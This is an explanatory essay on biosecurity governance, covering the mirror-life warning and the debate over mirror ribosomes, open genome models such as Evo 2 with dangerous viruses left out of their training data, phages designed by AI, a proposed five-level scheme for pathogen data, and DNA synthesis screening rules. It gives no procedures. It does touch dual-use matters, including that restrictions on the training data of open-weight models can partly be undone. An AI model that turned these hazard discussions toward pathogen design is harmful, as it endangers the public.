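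A narrower rule could have avoided most of this. The NIH could have kept the ban on making likely pandemic pathogens more transmissible or more deadly while letting its staff clear the tuberculosis and antibody projects, as they tried to do. Governments can also fund safer ways to answer the same scientific questions, which the Congressional Research Service lists as an option for Congress. Flu researchers can often work with individual viral proteins, or with strains too weak to cause an outbreak. These methods won't reveal everything that an experiment on a live, fully capable virus would, and Fouchier and Kawaoka have long argued that only the complete virus can show whether a set of changes allows it to spread. They may be right, but an accident in that experiment would do the most harm, and there is still little evidence that health officials need the results.

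## Mirror life: a call to stop before the technology exists

Mirror life means hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. People can debate it before anyone makes it, whereas governments began arguing about the modified flu viruses only after virologists had made them. Nobody has made a mirror organism, and most experts think nobody could for at least ten years. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror life, asked the world not to try to make it unless someone can show that it would be safe.

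### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but you can't turn one to match the other. Chemists call this property chirality, from the Greek word for hand. Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*, gives the example of carvone, which smells of spearmint in one form and of caraway in the other.

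Life uses only one of the two mirror-image forms of most of its molecules. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, while DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars, and nobody knows why. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution could not reverse this because it works in small steps, and every molecule would have to flip at once. A mirror organism could therefore only come from a laboratory.

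In theory, a cell made entirely of reversed molecules would work as well as an ordinary cell, because its parts would still fit each other. They would fit badly with the molecules in the rest of nature, and this mismatch makes mirror molecules useful. For example, mirror glucose tastes sweet but provides no calories, since our enzymes can't break it down, according to Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China. Drugs made from mirror molecules can last longer in the body for the same reason, and they tend to provoke a weaker immune response.

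The same properties would be alarming in a bacterium. Immune cells recognise bacteria with receptors that are handed, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. The body usually has to cut an invader's proteins into pieces to produce antibodies, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist this. The viruses that kill bacteria in nature couldn't infect a mirror bacterium, and microbes that swallowed one might not be able to digest it. Most antibiotics also depend on the handedness of their target.

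Bacteria regularly get into our bodies through tiny breaks in the skin or gut lining, and a healthy immune system clears them, but it might not clear mirror bacteria. Ordinary germs need special adaptations to infect a particular host. A germ that the immune system can't detect might need none, so it could threaten people, animals and plants.

### The warning in *Science*

The 38 scientists made this case in a short article, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues' *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), and in an accompanying 299-page technical report. They included two Nobel laureates and specialists in immunology, ecology, plant disease and synthetic biology. They also included Thomas Inglesby, who had estimated the risks of flu research with Marc Lipsitch, and Drew Endy, who helped organise the 2025 Asilomar meeting.

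In "Confronting risks of mirror life", a group of scientists wrote that they could not rule out a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and causing "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species". Even a mirror bacterium that could live in only a few places might do irreversible harm. They don't think safeguards would solve the problem. Researchers could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but evolution or human error might undo that dependence, and someone else could deliberately remove it. High-containment laboratories also have accidents.

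Treatments would protect some people and crops at best, because nobody could deliver them to entire ecosystems. Vaughn Cooper, a microbiologist who signed the warning, told Zadeh that "you can't bleach the earth". Hanks quotes the technical report's conclusion that releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria would have "little realistic prospect" of averting the damage.

The *Science* article acknowledges that much of its case is inference and calls its analysis "necessarily uncertain". It notes that scientists know less about the immune systems of plants and invertebrates, and it gives no probability for the catastrophe it describes. Most of the signers were sceptical at first, and they invited other experts to find mistakes.

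Their recommendation has several parts:

- Nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.
- Authorities should not permit research that aims to create them, and funders should announce that they won't pay for it.
- Governments should also prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and should consider monitoring sales of some ingredients.
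- Research on mirror molecules for medicine should face no new restrictions, and most work on artificial cells should continue.

UNESCO's rule for open science requires anyone who wants a restriction to justify it, but for mirror life, the *Science* article puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead.

### How some of the builders changed their minds

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation. They liked the idea of mirror bacteria best. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute recalls in Ornes' *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026). The foundation then gave about $4 million to a team that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota. Funders in China and Europe supported related projects.

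Chemists had pointed out the danger in *Science* as early as 1992, but the idea seemed too remote for anyone to examine. Glass remembers no immunologist or infectious disease specialist at the 2019 meeting. Chemists making mirror molecules and biologists trying to build artificial cells also knew little about each other's progress.

People outside the field raised the alarm about mirror life. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had been studying catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and in 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to work on them. Esvelt came to suspect that mirror organisms could cause unstoppable infections. In February 2022 he described his reasoning to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a flaw in it. Relman couldn't, so he took it to ecologists and immunologists, hoping they would. By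 late 2023 a larger group, including Adamala, was systematically trying to refute the claim.

Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, wasn't worried at first because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he looked at the steps that come before the body makes antibodies, starting with detection. Glass says he "started feeling ill" as he went further through the arguments.

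The 38 signers reached their conclusion by combining existing knowledge from several fields, not from a new experiment. That is a sensible way to find a danger that specialists in any one field could miss. Adamala and Glass were also arguing against their own earlier work and had little to gain from exaggerating, which gives the warning some extra weight. But the signatures are not independent judgements, because the signers had worked through the same arguments together and anyone who remained unconvinced had no reason to sign.

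### Meetings, statements and funders' promises

By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed an Asilomar entreaty for rules to prevent the creation of mirror life. The Institut Pasteur in Paris held a conference later that year, and the University of Manchester and the US National Academies followed in September. According to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), an American meeting with more than 125 participants instead discussed how rules could develop alongside the science and did not debate whether anyone should ever do the work.

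UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, published *Mirror Life*, which calls the risks of mirror molecules low but those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". The board asks states to agree on clear red lines, perhaps through a dedicated global forum, well before the technology is feasible.

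The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has announced that it will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports similar commitments from several other American funders, while Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on work that people might misuse. The US policy of July 2026 also bars federal money for creating mirror organisms.

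In November 2026 the American research institute RAND published Glickstein and colleagues' *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), which says scientists might be able to create mirror life in the next ten to 30 years. The technical report gave the same range in 2024. Matthew Nicotra, who co-wrote the guide, also signed the *Science* article, so the guide is not fully independent support for the estimate. The WHO's answers also repeat much of the article's reasoning, and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that grew out of the warning, has helped pay for some of the meetings. The long list of concerned institutions therefore shows that the warning has spread widely, but it adds little new evidence about the danger.

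In January 2025, British officials held a roundtable with a more mixed group of experts. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) reports that they agreed mirror organisms carry clear risks and that funders and governments should prevent self-replicating ones. They also noted that the mismatch that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system might make it worse at causing disease. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. The experts thought mirror organisms were "at least decades away", but couldn't rule out a breakthrough.

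None of these statements amounts to an international ban. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not adopted a moratorium. He thinks a promise not to do research aimed directly at mirror life is a simple thing to ask for.

### Where to draw the line

Banning only the finished organism would leave scientists free to do most of the work needed to create it. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the warning and founded a company that explores mirror proteins, says in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that the line should not be "just before the final bad outcome", because crossing it even slightly would put the world at risk. But drawing the line earlier would also stop more of the useful research.

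Most of the argument concerns the ribosome, the part of a cell that reads genetic instructions and builds proteins. A mirror ribosome would build mirror proteins. Zhu, whose laboratory has been trying to make a simplified version since 2016, thinks it would probably speed up drug discovery drastically. Dozens of mirror molecules are already candidates for treating cancer, infections and other diseases. Adamala wants to stop before the ribosome because she thinks getting from there to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Glass told Zadeh that a working mirror ribosome would change the ten-to-30-year estimate. Zhu replies that his ribosome could make only short proteins and would still be a huge step away from a living cell.

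| Proposed limit | Who supports it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No research that aims to create a mirror organism | Fady, as a first step | It misses people who make the components for other reasons |
| No complete mirror genome or full set of mirror proteins | Adamala and colleagues | It leaves the mirror ribosome undecided |
| No mirror ribosome | Adamala; Fady would also prefer this | It may slow the development of medicines |
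| A maximum size for mirror DNA | Suggested at the Government Office for Science roundtable | It could hold back the use of long-lasting mirror DNA to store data |
| No special limits before someone builds an artificial cell of normal handedness | Zhu | It relies on having enough time afterwards |

How much research would lose by stopping short of a mirror ribosome depends on how well chemists can make mirror molecules without one. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the warning, says in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that advances in chemical synthesis have made mirror cells unnecessary for producing mirror molecules. But the British roundtable thought that chemists still can't make some promising mirror molecules on a large scale. Zhu's group needed nearly four years to make one large protein fragment, which suggests that he is trying to solve a real problem.

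But his problem concerns large molecules, and he wants to solve it with a ribosome in a test tube. Nothing he describes requires a living mirror bacterium, so a ban on mirror bacteria would do very little harm to medicine, though a ban on mirror ribosomes would do real harm. Fady says he could accept mirror ribosomes if nobody ever put one into a cell. That would be a reasonable compromise if anyone could enforce it, but people who hadn't accepted that condition could also use a published method for making the ribosome.

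### Those who think the alarm is premature

Zhu made the fullest case against early limits in *Nature* in September 2025. He agrees that nobody should create anything that endangers health or the environment, whether mirror-image or not. But he thinks a mirror organism is so far beyond present science that restricting basic research now would be like banning alternating current before cities had electricity, or gene cloning long before it produced insulin for diabetics. He argues that if such a distant danger justifies a moratorium, so do countless others in physics, chemistry and computing.

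He proposes waiting for a checkpoint, the first artificial cell of normal handedness that can reproduce itself. Nobody can build one yet, even from parts taken out of living cells, and he expects a mirror version to be much harder. Governments would still have time to write rules at that point, and they would know more about what they were regulating. Researchers might also have tools to detect and destroy mirror organisms. Meanwhile, he and more than a dozen colleagues have agreed to set their own ethical boundaries.

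Zhu's example of insulin only partly supports his argument. Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, yet bacteria were making human insulin by the end of the decade. His checkpoint also depends on a long gap between the two kinds of cell, and the length of that gap is in dispute. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Adamala said that mirror life doesn't depend on breakthroughs that might never happen. If she is right, international negotiations could easily take longer than the science. Still, Zhu has a good argument against restricting everything that contains mirror molecules, though the 2024 article doesn't recommend that either.

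Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that a mirror bacterium would thrive even if someone made it. It would live in a world full of food it can't digest and face fierce competition from natural microbes. Oehm answers that some nutrients have no handedness and are common enough in bodies and in the environment. He accepts that mirror bacteria would grow more slowly, but he expects them to die more slowly as well. A simple equation shows what they disagree about. If cells divide at a rate *b* and die at a rate *d*, a population that starts at *N*₀ grows as

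N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

In a settled population of ordinary bacteria, the birth rate *b* and the death rate *d* are about equal. Suppose both are 1 per day, and a shortage of food halves *b* for the mirror version. The mirror population then doubles about every three days if a lack of predators cuts *d* by three quarters, but dies out if *d* falls by only a third. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Slow growth alone wouldn't make the organism safe, though Ellington is right that the food problem deserves more attention.

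David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, questions whether the immune system would be helpless against mirror bacteria. He points out in BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Bacteria also carry complex sugars called glycans, which are less uniform in handedness than proteins, and Zhu notes that these might let the immune system detect a mirror bacterium. Perrin adds that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects mirror organisms to be much less dangerous than drug-resistant germs.

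Hand's concern about the first steps of detection is a partial reply, since an immune response to an injected molecule doesn't show that the body would notice a few living bacteria in time. According to Ireland, computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, but the evidence on immunity is less certain. The WHO accepts that new treatments for people should be possible, though hard to make and distribute quickly. Perrin's points therefore make human extinction look less likely, but they are less reassuring about wild plants and animals, which nobody can treat with antibiotics.

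Ellington also objects that scientists know too little to assess the risk. He ranks mirror life at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* quotes Gigi Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins specialist who criticised the American pathogen policy, calling the concerns "very theoretical". She thinks bans on research or funding are premature. The British roundtable also concluded that many of the risks would remain unknown unless mirror life were created.

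Scientists can still expose immune cells to separate mirror molecules and check antibiotics against mirror versions of their targets, and Fady's centre offers grants for this kind of work. In November 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that it may now be possible to detect mirror organisms, which the roundtable had said existing surveillance could not do. But no safe experiment can show how a living mirror bacterium would behave in a forest or an ocean. The "compelling evidence" that would lift the proposed ban may therefore never arrive, and Esvelt says that the pause should perhaps last indefinitely. The present evidence is probably enough to justify permanently banning an organism that hardly anyone needs, though a permanent ban on a valuable technology would need much better evidence.

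Other critics worry about priorities. Alexander Titus, a member of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, told Zadeh that a doomsday scenario distracts from measurable biological threats, and that biosecurity risks becoming "the boy who cried wolf". Zadeh also connects the alarm to Coefficient Giving's links with longtermism, the view that decisions today should give heavy weight to the welfare of people in the distant future. On that view, even a very unlikely extinction deserves a lot of attention. But the case against mirror bacteria doesn't depend on longtermism, since someone who cares only about people alive today could reject the experiment because it offers so little in return.

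### Why agreement came easily, and how far it goes

James Smith, who leads the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told Ornes that he thinks no one really believes "at this stage that we should make mirror life". Biologists have never agreed nearly this much about flu research.

The small expected benefit best explains the agreement. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the clearest use for mirror bacteria would be to make specialised molecules that chemists can already make in other ways, and that mirror biology is a tiny part of synthetic biology. The dispute over mirror ribosomes supports this explanation. It involves many of the same scientists and the same feared organism, but mirror ribosomes have a plausible medical use, and the scientists disagree about them.

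Commercial interests follow the same pattern. No company's business depends on a mirror bacterium, but several are developing mirror drugs. Sven Klussmann, who founded one of them, says in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* that "we should not restrict research too early". David Van Valen, who founded another, thinks most of the concerns are overblown. Not everyone with a commercial interest shares these views, though. Oehm has a company in the same field and favors caution.

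Agreement was also easier because few researchers had to give up projects, though Adamala and some others did. No research group is known to be trying to create a mirror organism today, whereas the biologists of 1974 had to put aside experiments they were already able to do. Most people who endorse a ban on mirror life give up nothing by doing so, so their support is weak evidence of how they would act if a mirror cell became both feasible and profitable. Having few capable laboratories doesn't guarantee agreement either. Zhu's is one of the most advanced, and if it succeeds with the ribosome, the restraint of all the others will matter much less.

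Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, thinks a halt needs "something with teeth", and that funders and publishers should provide it because scientific careers depend on them. This would reach most academic biologists but not a secret state programme, as Lentzos concedes when she says it would stop "legitimate progress".

### Whether the warning was itself a hazard

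The group that issued the warning had to decide how much to say in public. For several years the discussion had taken place mostly in private. Before publication, members briefed the White House, the US National Security Agency, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments, and reached the Chinese government indirectly. The group then released a technical report on how dangerous mirror bacteria would be and how feasible it is to make them.

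The warning was an information hazard in Bostrom's terms, mainly because it drew attention to the idea. Someone looking for a catastrophic weapon can now find one named in a long document signed by Nobel laureates. The geneticist George Church, who also signed, has said that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from the published research. That makes the added risk harder to dismiss, but it also means much of the relevant knowledge was public before the warning.

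Keeping the risk secret would also have been dangerous, because the people most likely to create mirror life were well-meaning scientists who didn't know about it. In 2019 they had just won public money to work towards mirror life. Nobody could have asked all of them to stop without giving a reason, which is the problem Bostrom describes in his story about Szilard and the easy atomic bomb. Secrecy would also have prevented critics such as Perrin and Zhu from challenging the argument. A contributor to the online discussion *Technical report on mirror bacteria* adds that biosecurity debates had lacked a concrete example that people could discuss openly.

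The timing also favoured publication. No one who reads the report today can build the organism, so governments have years to act on the same information. Publishing a warning about something a small group could make next month would be much harder to justify. The detailed chapters on feasibility are the most debatable part, because they could be the most useful to someone with bad intentions. But without them, outsiders would have had to take the estimate of 10 to 30 years on trust.

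So far the warning has attracted less attention than its authors might have hoped or feared. In October 2025, Zadeh watched Adamala speak at a large synthetic biology competition in Paris. When the organisers asked the audience beforehand what they knew about mirror life, most had barely heard of it, if at all. Young biologists like these will have to keep to any limit their elders agree on, so for now too little awareness of the danger is probably a bigger problem than too much.

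## AI models for biology and the data they are trained on

Nobody can make a mirror organism yet, but anyone with powerful enough computers can already download and run an AI model that generates DNA sequences. The best known is Evo 2, which its developers released in February 2025 with its code and training data. But they excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from that data. Some biosecurity researchers now hope that restricting a small amount of data in this way could let nearly everything else stay open.

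### How a genome model works

DNA is a long sequence of four chemical letters. A genome model learns from such sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. It predicts the next letter from the letters before it, and training adjusts its weights to make the right letter more likely. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that the same training lets Evo 2 generate new sequences by repeatedly predicting the next letter.

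Researchers measure how well a model knows a kind of DNA by its perplexity. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on to the *N* letters that actually came next, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*)

A model that predicted every letter correctly and with certainty would have a perplexity of 1, while one that always gave each of the four letters a 25% chance would have a perplexity of 4, the same as random guessing. High perplexity on a kind of DNA therefore means that the model has learned little about it.

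Researchers also use these probabilities to interpret mutations. They compare the probability the model gives a normal gene with the one it gives the same gene with one letter changed. A large drop suggests that the change is harmful, because genes with such changes have rarely survived evolution. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports that Evo 2 was over 90% accurate at distinguishing harmless from potentially harmful variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

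The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, built Evo 2 with the chipmaker Nvidia and scientists from several universities. They trained it on more than 9 trillion letters of DNA from over 128,000 genomes. Training took several months on more than 2,000 Nvidia chips. The model can process up to a million letters at once.

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes the release as fully open. It includes the weights, the training data, and the code for training and running the model, which is much more than many AI companies release when they call a model open. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an update from March 2026, when *Nature* published the research, reports more than 100,000 downloads of the models from one website and 48,000 of the dataset. Other groups have used Evo 2 to study the genetic risk of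 Alzheimer's disease and to assess mutations in farm animals. One group made a compact version for studying how DNA folds, which cut the time and memory needed for later work by a factor of 500. Making that version would have been much harder if the developers had only let people query the model through a controlled service.

### Leaving out dangerous viruses

The developers excluded the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi). They kept those of bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria.

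Brixi and colleagues then tested Evo 2 on the excluded viruses and found that its perplexity was high. Its predictions about mutations in the proteins of human viruses also showed no correlation with laboratory measurements of how well the altered proteins worked. On bacterial and human proteins, by contrast, Evo 2 was competitive with the best models of its kind. When the developers tested whether it would produce proteins from dangerous viruses, the sequences were "effectively random", according to the Arc Institute.

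The developers of ESM3, an AI model for proteins, took a similar precaution by leaving viral proteins out of its training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) notes that this made ESM3 noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses. In both cases, the loss also affects people with good intentions, such as a vaccine developer who wants a model's help predicting how a virus might change.

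Bloomfield and colleagues describe later work that found people can partly undo such an exclusion once a model's weights are public. A company running a controlled service could respond to such a discovery by changing the service, but the Arc Institute can't change the copies people have already downloaded. Exclusion still offers some protection, but that protection may not be permanent.

One group of developers also made the decision to leave data out by itself, so this was withholding rather than a collective restriction. Another team could train a similar model without excluding anything, and the least cautious team would then determine how much risk everyone faces. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want an open process for deciding which data is too dangerous, so that individual developers don't have to decide alone.

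### The first viruses designed by AI

In April 2025, *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* noted that nobody had yet made any of Evo 2's genomes in a laboratory to see whether they worked. By that September, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University had posted a preprint describing working phages designed with the Evo models. *Science* published the research in August 2026.

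Of the 285 designs the team tested, 16 reproduced and stopped the growth of their target bacteria, and these had no effect on unrelated strains. Zhang (2026), in *AI首次从零生成功能性病毒，此类技术带来的生物安全问题不容忽视*, a report in a Chinese science newspaper, adds that some performed as well as comparable natural phages. Some of the new designs could also overcome the defences of two bacterial strains that resist the natural phage. This is promising for medicine, because doctors need new ways to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

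The phages don't threaten people because they infect only bacteria. Their genomes have just 11 genes, and the Arc Institute calls the work a proof of concept for larger designs. The work gives no direct evidence about whether AI could design a virus that infects people, since the developers had kept such viruses out of the training data. But it showed that a model could write a complete, working viral genome, within months of reviewers describing that as an open question.

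Experts responded mostly to that speed. Zhang quotes a commentary published alongside the research, which argued that the question was no longer whether such design would emerge but whether society could build effective oversight for it. Pappas likewise concluded in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that research was outpacing regulation. The phage team advised anyone who designs whole genomes to consult safety specialists throughout the project, and thought existing safety rules could work for this research with some changes.

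Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argued for building several layers of defence while there is still time. Waiting for proof that AI can help make a biological weapon would mean waiting until someone has the capability, or has used it. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, but the phages make it somewhat easier because they show where the technology is going without hurting anyone.

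In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) warn that biological capabilities once limited to state programmes are increasingly available to others. They attribute this to cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation as well as AI. Only one of their chapters on possible responses is about prevention, and the others cover detecting outbreaks, tracing attacks to their source, and responding and recovering. These measures are close to the defensive side of differential technology development and would also help against natural diseases.

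### Five levels of data

If a model's abilities depend on its training data, one way to limit them is to restrict the data before anyone trains a model. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues proposed such a limit in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026. The lawyer Doni Bloomfield and the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu lead the project. Their co-authors include Michael Imperiale, who had doubted that another Asilomar could succeed, and Thomas Inglesby, who helped estimate the risks of flu research.

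Bloomfield and Pannu recount in a *Scaling Laws* interview (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) that the idea came out of the 2025 Asilomar meeting. More than 100 researchers there endorsed an entreaty calling for data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI, such as developing biological weapons. This was far more support than an entreaty needed, but the researchers were endorsing only the general aim, since the detailed scheme came later.

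The scheme sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could be expected to learn from it. The name is modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the numbers in the two systems don't correspond.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biology | Everyone, with no restrictions |
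| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | People with managed access, whose use is logged |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics persist, change hosts or escape detection | People whose identity has been confirmed |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | People with approval for a particular use |
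| 4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | People who pass screening in advance, under the closest monitoring |

For the two highest levels, Bloomfield and colleagues want scientists to work in secure research environments. A researcher sends code to where the data is held, the code runs there, and only results that pass a check can leave. Medical researchers already work this way. OpenSAFELY, for example, lets approved teams in England analyse patient records without downloading them. The biological version would need much more computing power because researchers would use it to train AI models, not just to produce statistics.

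The limits would apply only to newly created data. Governments would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, since sharing data quickly is most valuable then. Bloomfield and colleagues also want the categories to be narrow and clear enough that scientists can tell which level their data will fall into before starting an experiment.

Bloomfield and colleagues base their enforcement plans on the failures of earlier American rules. Those rules mostly bound scientists with government grants, so the new ones should also cover private laboratories. The NIH often oversaw research it also funded, so Congress should create an independent Pathogen Data Board. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer, and scientists have complained that some of their decisions are arbitrary. The board would therefore have to meet deadlines, and researchers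 could appeal to someone neutral. If Congress is slow, Bloomfield and colleagues would accept temporary rules from funders such as the NIH, as happened after the first Asilomar conference.

These proposals avoid several faults of the July 2026 policy on pathogen experiments, which binds only institutions with federal funding and relies on vague terms. But clear categories are hard to write, and Bloomfield and colleagues say theirs need much more work.

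Bloomfield and colleagues' main doubt is whether types of data match types of ability as neatly as their levels require. They expect measurements of how viruses behave to matter more than genetic sequences alone, because cells and bodies are so complicated that it is hard to predict from a sequence how a virus will act in them. Yet some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If future models can generalise in this way, the levels would have to change. Bloomfield and colleagues call their scheme a "set of hypotheses" and ask for experiments to test it. Those experiments would need care, because a precise public answer about which data is most dangerous would be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

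### Whether guarding data could keep models open

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the most sensitive data would make it safer to publish AI models. If people can't get the data that would give a model a dangerous ability, there is less reason to worry about who has the model. Developers might also need fewer complicated safeguards. This would be much better for science than restricting the models, since thousands of people use a model like Evo 2 and very few of them need data from the highest levels.

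The tests of Evo 2 support the first step of the argument, because the model performed poorly on what its developers had left out of its training data. The second step is harder, since it requires keeping the data away from everyone who might misuse it. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They take some hope from the Human Genome Project, where several countries agreed on how to share data.

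Restrictions on pathogen data would be harder to maintain than the Human Genome Project's data-sharing rules. The project's two main funders could write the rules into their grants, but no two funders have that much control over pathogen research. A breach would also be harder to reverse. A centre that released its human DNA sequences late kept a little data from others for a few months, whereas a single laboratory that publishes restricted pathogen data makes it permanently available to everyone, even if all the others show restraint.

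Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop researchers from taking a model's weights out of a secure environment if they had trained it on the most hazardous data. The restricted models would probably include some of the most useful ones for vaccine developers. Their scheme would therefore keep general models open partly by restricting specialised ones, which seems a reasonable trade-off if qualified scientists can still use the specialised models.

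#### Slower responses to outbreaks

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response? (2026)*, a commentary from the University of Virginia, considers how the scheme would have applied in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, before most governments had begun to respond. Moderna and BioNTech were using shared research to choose vaccine candidates before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. The commentary suggests that much of this early research would have fallen into the scheme's two highest levels.

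Bloomfield and colleagues include an exception that would let panels of experts lift the limits. But in January 2020 such a panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how serious the virus was, and it might not have met yet. The commentary generally supports the proposal but recommends an exception that works quickly, without a committee's deliberation.

An automatic rule would answer most of that objection. For instance, limits could lapse as soon as a country reports an unusual outbreak to the WHO, and a panel could restore them for later data if the alarm proved false. Data released in the meantime would stay public, but an outbreak that spreads while scientists wait for permission could do far more harm. The rule would also need to cover close relatives of the outbreak virus, since the Covid vaccines built partly on years of research into MERS, a related disease.

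#### Scientists in poorer countries

Access controls could also favour scientists at rich and famous institutions. Secure environments with enough computing power for AI are expensive, and Bloomfield and colleagues ask Congress to pay for a shared one so that small laboratories can take part. Congress has little reason to do the same for a laboratory in Jakarta or Kinshasa. A scientist there might find it harder to prove their credentials to a foreign board, or to appeal if the board refused them access.

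Indonesia's refusal to share its flu samples in 2007 shows how this could backfire. A country that supplies samples might well withhold them if it had to ask an American board for permission to use the resulting data, and that would weaken disease surveillance everywhere. Guaranteed places for scientists from the countries that provide samples would lower the risk, as would secure environments in several regions, but the proposal includes neither.

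#### Data that is already public

The proposal would not restrict the virus genomes that scientists have been publishing for decades. Critics can fairly ask what limiting new data would achieve when anyone can download those genomes. Bloomfield and colleagues answer that the most worrying abilities probably depend on detailed measurements of how viruses behave, which are expensive to make and require expertise. If so, much of the important data doesn't exist yet.

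This answer is weakest for level 1, because models can already learn the general patterns of viruses from public sequences and because so many biologists use that kind of data. It is considerably stronger for level 4, where there is less data and fewer people need it. Governments could start with the highest level and extend the limits to lower levels only if experiments showed that the data mattered. That would also affect the fewest scientists if the doubts about matching data with abilities prove justified.

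### What the rules covered by late 2026

The data levels were still a proposal at the end of 2026. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) described the US government's own biological data as "fragmented, siloed, and ungoverned". Judd proposed replacing the agencies' separate agreements with a single framework with tiers of access, partly for security and partly to make the data easier for AI developers to combine.

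American rules on the models were nearly as limited. The July 2026 policy on pathogen research calls for monitoring the dangers of AI (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026), but it leaves most purely computational work unrestricted. A laboratory could normally still publish a model like Evo 2. The government also promotes AI in science through the Genesis Mission, a programme it started in November 2025 to speed up research.

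Policy is most developed for DNA synthesis, the making of physical DNA from a written sequence. Biologists order DNA from specialist companies or make it on benchtop machines in their own laboratories. Synthesis screening means checking both the customer and the requested sequence before making the DNA. It applies only when someone tries to make DNA, leaving papers, data and models open, so it restricts open science less than any limit on information would.

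Companies began screening orders for synthetic DNA voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA and showed that the technology was dual-use. In April 2024 the White House told researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In a May 2025 order on pathogen research, President Trump told agencies to revise or replace that framework.

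The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, summarises it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run jobs that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers had largely vouched for their own compliance.

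The policy still applies only to people who take federal research money. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would go further.

| | November 2026 policy | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and the suppliers that want their business | Every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States |
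| Who checks the suppliers | NIST tests suppliers and their software | The Commerce Department sets up audits, with surprise tests |
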